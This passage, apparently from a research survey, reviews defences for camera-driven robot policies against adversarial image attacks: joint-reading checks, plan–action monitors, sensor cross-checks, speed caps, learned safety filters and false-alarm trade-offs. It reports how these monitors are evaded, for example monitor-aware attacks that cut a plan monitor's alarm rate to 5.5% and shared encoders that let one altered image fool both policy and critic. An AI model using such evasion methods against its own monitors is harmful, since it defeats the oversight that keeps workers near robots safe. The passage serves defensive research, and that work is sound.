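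Detectors that look only at the image do nearly as well as the joint check against ordinary patches. The usual measure is the *AUC*, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attacked input a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Against the seven patches on OpenVLA, the best image-only detector averaged between 0.94 and 0.99, and the joint check scored at least 0.99. Independent evidence is most useful when the false image looks normal. When Wang and colleagues added a natural-looking second robot arm to the picture, five image-only detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.78, while the joint check scored 0.97.

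The researchers also attacked their own check using full knowledge of how it works. Patches that evaded the check did little more damage than random noise, and it still detected the patches that remained harmful. This is better evidence than most defences have, but it covers only two versions of one attack, on one policy and one group of tasks.

These experiments also support the earlier suspicion that the 2024 patches mislead a policy about where its own arm is, which would help explain why a single patch can disrupt many tasks. Wang and colleagues found vectors that strongly resembled the robot's at the location of one of those patches. When they required a patch to leave the robot's own vectors intact, it lost most of its effect.

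The check's main limit is that it detects only errors about the robot itself. The researchers acknowledge that an attack could change how a policy perceives objects without affecting how it perceives the arm. If a patch only hid a worker, the perceived arm position would still match the joint readings, and the check would miss the attack. The check also needs a camera that can see the robot's body, and a forward-facing camera on a warehouse robot may not.

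A second check compares the camera image with the robot's movement. If the joints have moved, the view from a camera that sees the arm should have changed to match. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that compares successive images with joint readings and recent actions. In simulation, a fixed checkerboard pattern over part of the camera image cut the success rate of the policy π0 from 93.0% to 49.3%, and the monitor raised it to 90.3%. The pattern was not optimised against the policy, and the study did not test the monitor against an attacker who knew about it.

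### Comparing the plan with the task

Some robot models write a short plan before they act. A monitor could check the plan and raise an alarm if it doesn't fit the robot's task or movements. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) tested this idea on one such model, DeepThinkVLA. The monitor scores whether the plan is well formed and names the right object, direction and use of the gripper.

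| What the researchers changed | AUC of the monitor |
|---|---|
| Plan: wrong object named | 0.996 |
| Plan: wrong object named, by an attacker who knows the monitor | 0.259 and 0.493 |
| Image: small adversarial changes | 0.55 to 0.69 |
| Image: random noise | 0.46 and 0.63 |

The near-perfect score came almost entirely from one part of the monitor, which checks whether the plan and the user's instruction name the same object. The researchers call the monitor a plan–action check, but the parts that check direction and gripper did no better than chance on this attack. In a live test, an attacker who knew about the monitor disrupted tasks as much as before, but the share of runs that triggered an alarm fell from 98.9% to 5.5%. The monitor flagged 6.3% of runs when there was no attack.

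Altered images didn't even require an attacker who knew about the monitor. Reasoning that starts from a false image can stay consistent because the plan and the action both depend on the same vectors. If R writes the plan r and D chooses the action a, then

r = R(F(w), ℓ)  and  a = D(F(w), ℓ, r)

When an attack makes the warehouse robot's perception of the aisle with the worker, F(w₁), equal to its perception of the empty aisle, F(w₀), the robot plans to drive down a clear aisle and does so. The plan matches both the instruction and the action, and conflicts only with the actual state of the aisle, which the monitor can't observe.

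The measurements fit this account. The average consistency score for clean images was 0.867 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no image change shifted it by more than 0.022. Trinh and colleagues also give an upper limit of 0.133 on the shift, but this limit describes their data and doesn't rule out a larger shift from another attack.

Writing a plan didn't clearly make the policy more robust either. DeepThinkVLA resisted strong image attacks better than two models that don't write plans, but the models differed in many other ways. When the researchers switched off its planning and added random noise to the images, they found no clear change in success.

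### Comparing one sensor with another

A second sensor can contradict a false image if it observes the same part of the world. Feng and colleagues give the example of a drone whose camera indicates a sudden change of speed. If its motion sensors register no acceleration, a monitor can reject one of the readings, after allowing for noise and timing differences.

With only two sensors, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which sensor to trust. With three, the robot can use the median. If two uncompromised sensors measure a speed of 1.0 and 1.1 metres per second and a spoofed one reports 5, the median is 1.1. The median stays within the range of the uncompromised sensors' readings as long as those sensors are the majority. Feng and colleagues similarly note that such methods work only with enough trustworthy sensors.

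Agreement between sensors is weaker evidence if one attacker can reach several of them. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) inserted matching false objects into the camera and LiDAR data of 400 recorded street scenes. The detection system accepted the false object in 85.5% of the scenes (88% for cars and 83% for pedestrians). The researchers edited recordings rather than attacking physical sensors, so this rate applies only if an attacker has already made both sensors register the same false object at the same moment and in the same place, which is the difficult part.

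Adding sensors makes an attack harder, especially when they work on different physical principles. It helps less when the attack uses a real object. A camera and a LiDAR would both correctly detect a sign with a false order on it, so comparing their outputs would not reveal the attack.

### Can a sensor signal be authenticated?

A camera can sign its data cryptographically, which lets the robot's computer confirm which device sent the picture and that nobody changed it on the way. This would stop an intruder on the robot's network from substituting another video, but it would not stop an attack on the scene or the light. Feng and colleagues add that confirming a device's identity doesn't establish that its software is intact, so a genuine camera with altered software could still pass the check.

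A physical signal can be authenticated only if its sender can mark it. Satellites could mark their signals, and Feng and colleagues attribute much of GPS's vulnerability to the lack of robust signal authentication. LiDAR fingerprinting works on the same principle. An ordinary camera has no equivalent because it collects light from whatever is in front of it, and objects such as a worker's jacket can't mark the light they reflect.

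### Limits that need no perception

The simplest outside check ignores the question of what the model perceives. A separate controller sits between the model and the motors and caps the speed:

executed speed = min(requested speed, v_max)

The cap holds for every value of F(w), including a false one. A moving robot's kinetic energy is ½mv², so a 100-kilogram robot carries about 113 joules at 1.5 metres per second but only 4.5 joules at 0.3. A robot that drives into a worker at the lower speed has still made the mistake, but it carries a twenty-fifth of the energy. Designers can base such limits on ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, which lists how much force, pressure and energy the human body can tolerate.

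The cap has to work even if the rest of the robot fails. Feng and colleagues recommend that stop functions keep working when an attacker has taken over the main controller, and that they not rely only on the robot's ordinary commands. They also warn that attackers can target stop functions that run through software or wireless links.

A permanent speed cap slows the robot even when nobody is near. Its operator may want to allow higher speeds at those times, but then the controller has to detect people, and its protection depends on the sensor it uses. If it relies on the robot's main camera, an attack that hides a worker from the camera can also lift the speed limit. A separate scanner avoids this, though researchers have also hidden pedestrians from LiDAR. Speed and force limits also do little to prevent harms that don't require high speed or force, such as a robot gently placing a power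 bank on a hot stove.

### Safety filters that trust the camera

A *safety filter* is a more flexible controller that checks each proposed action. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) allows an action if it meets a learned safety constraint. If the action doesn't, the filter searches for the nearest one that does, and if it finds none, it switches to a fallback policy.

Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, point out that most filters assume the robot has a correct estimate of its own state, such as its position and heading. An attacker who falsifies that estimate can make the filter approve a dangerous action. Their own filter assumes that an attacker may have changed every pixel by up to a fixed amount. From the image, it calculates a set X that contains every state the vehicle could really be in. It then lets the proposed action u through only if

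min over s in X of V( next state from s under u ) ≥ 0

where V is zero or more in any state from which the vehicle can still stay safe. The minimum also covers disturbances such as unexpected drift. If the action fails this test, the filter chooses the one with the best worst case.

In a simulation of an aircraft taxiing along a runway, altered images steered the unprotected aircraft off the edge, but the filter kept it on the runway. Rober and colleagues prove that the filter keeps the vehicle safe under stated conditions, including that the pixel changes stay within the limit and that the uncertainty about the vehicle's state isn't too large. A patch usually exceeds that pixel limit. A higher limit would cover stronger attacks, but would also enlarge X and make the filter interfere more. The simulation used images of only 8 by 16 pixels and described the aircraft with only three state variables,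 and the preparatory calculation grows exponentially with the number of these variables.

Learned filters can handle more complicated robots, but without a proven guarantee. *FAITH* (2026) proves a result for an ideal filter and notes that the result may not hold for the deployed filter, which only approximates the ideal. A fixed speed cap is much cruder, but an engineer can verify it completely.

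Learned filters and *safety critics*, networks that estimate how safe an action is, often use the same camera as the policy they are meant to check. Some also share its encoder. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) found that filters built on DINOv2, a public encoder that robot policies also use, performed well on all the tasks it tested. Two networks with the same encoder are likely to misread the same altered image, so an attack that deceives the policy may almost always deceive the check too. A critic with a different encoder would be harder to deceive at the same time as the policy, but altered images often transfer between encoders, and neither critic could detect that the camera had been spoofed.

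*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) uses a critic to guide training, and starts the critic's encoder from the policy's own where one is available. The critic doesn't run after training, so it isn't an outside check. In five simulated environments, this training reduced the penalty for safety violations by an average of 57% compared with the best earlier method. Safety also held up fairly well under unfamiliar colours and lighting. The paper suggests that the critic becomes more cautious when the picture is unfamiliar, but that can't explain the finished policy's behaviour, because the critic no longer runs. None of these tests involved an attacker.

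### How many false alarms can a robot afford?

A robot that checks 10 frames a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If the check wrongly raises an alarm on 0.1% of normal frames, the robot gets

36,000 × 0.001 = 36 false alarms an hour

A check that runs 10 times a second with a 0.1% false alarm rate raises one false alarm every 100 seconds on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 30-second task is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%.

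Current checks have higher error rates than that. At the threshold that Wang and colleagues chose, their joint check detected 97.8% of attacked frames on OpenVLA and wrongly flagged 1.7% of clean ones. At 10 frames a second, that would be 612 false alarms an hour, and a robot that stopped for each one would hardly move. The false alarms did little harm in the simulator because the check only made the policy ignore part of the image.

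Waiting for several alarms in a row before responding can reduce false alarms. If errors were independent, three consecutive false alarms at a rate of 1.7% would occur about once every six hours. But errors in neighbouring frames are rarely independent, because glare that causes a false alarm in one frame is usually still there in the next. Waiting also delays the response, and at 1.5 metres per second, the robot travels 30 centimetres between the first alarm and the third.

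False alarms are a bigger problem because attacks are rare. Suppose a robot works 2,000 hours a year and faces one attack in that time. With 36 false alarms an hour, its operators would see 72,000 false alarms for each real one and would soon stop checking them. Some of these alarms would still be useful because they would point to real faults. For example, the joint check can often detect that someone has knocked the camera a few degrees out of position.

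False alarms can also distort the comparison of defences. Trinh and colleagues found that combining their plan monitor with a detector for unusual movements seemed to raise success under attack by 24.6 points over the plan monitor alone. But at the threshold used for that comparison, the plan monitor stopped the robot in 40% to 67% of normal runs. When the researchers set both defences to about the same false-alarm rate, the combination did worse than the plan monitor alone. It also lowered success by about 8 points when there was no attack. The researchers counted every stopped run as a failure, so no monitor could have raised success above the undefended level. The result therefore doesn't show whether stopping prevented any harm.

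### What should the robot do when an alarm sounds?

Stopping is the natural response, but it may be what the attacker wants. Yu and colleagues cite FreezeVLA, an attack that uses altered images to make a robot stay still. Feng and colleagues describe how a phantom obstacle can trigger emergency braking, which can cause a crash if another car is close behind.

For a slow warehouse robot, stopping when a check raises an alarm is often acceptable, since a local attacker can already stop it by putting a box in the aisle. The risk is greater if one altered image could stop a whole fleet.

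The choice depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, H the harm from carrying on if it is, and C the cost of stopping for nothing. Stopping is worthwhile if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

Slowing down disrupts a robot's work less than stopping, so it makes sense at a lower p. The robot could therefore slow down at the first alarm, check another sensor, and stop and call someone only if the doubt remains.

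Yu and colleagues tested two responses to delayed camera images. When the images arrived three frames late, π0 still completed 76.2% of its tasks without protection. A rule that held the robot still whenever the images were out of date reduced this to zero. A graded monitor, which corrected for the delay where it could and shortened the robot's movements, raised it to 86.0%.

When the picture froze completely, the monitor abandoned the task and brought the robot to a controlled stop in all 2,000 runs. The robot made an average of two small movements after the monitor detected the problem. Without the stop function, it made 259 more. Stopping sacrificed few successful runs, because the unprotected policy completed only 3% of tasks with a frozen picture. The researchers do not guarantee that the stop avoids collisions.

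Working out what caused an alarm also takes time, and Li and colleagues warn that the delay can cause the collision the monitor was meant to prevent. They describe faster methods that return the robot to an earlier safe state without first diagnosing the fault. But that state may no longer be safe if a worker has since stepped into the space the robot would return to. Standing still isn't always safe, because a drone has to stay in the air until it can land and an arm holding a heavy load has to keep holding it.
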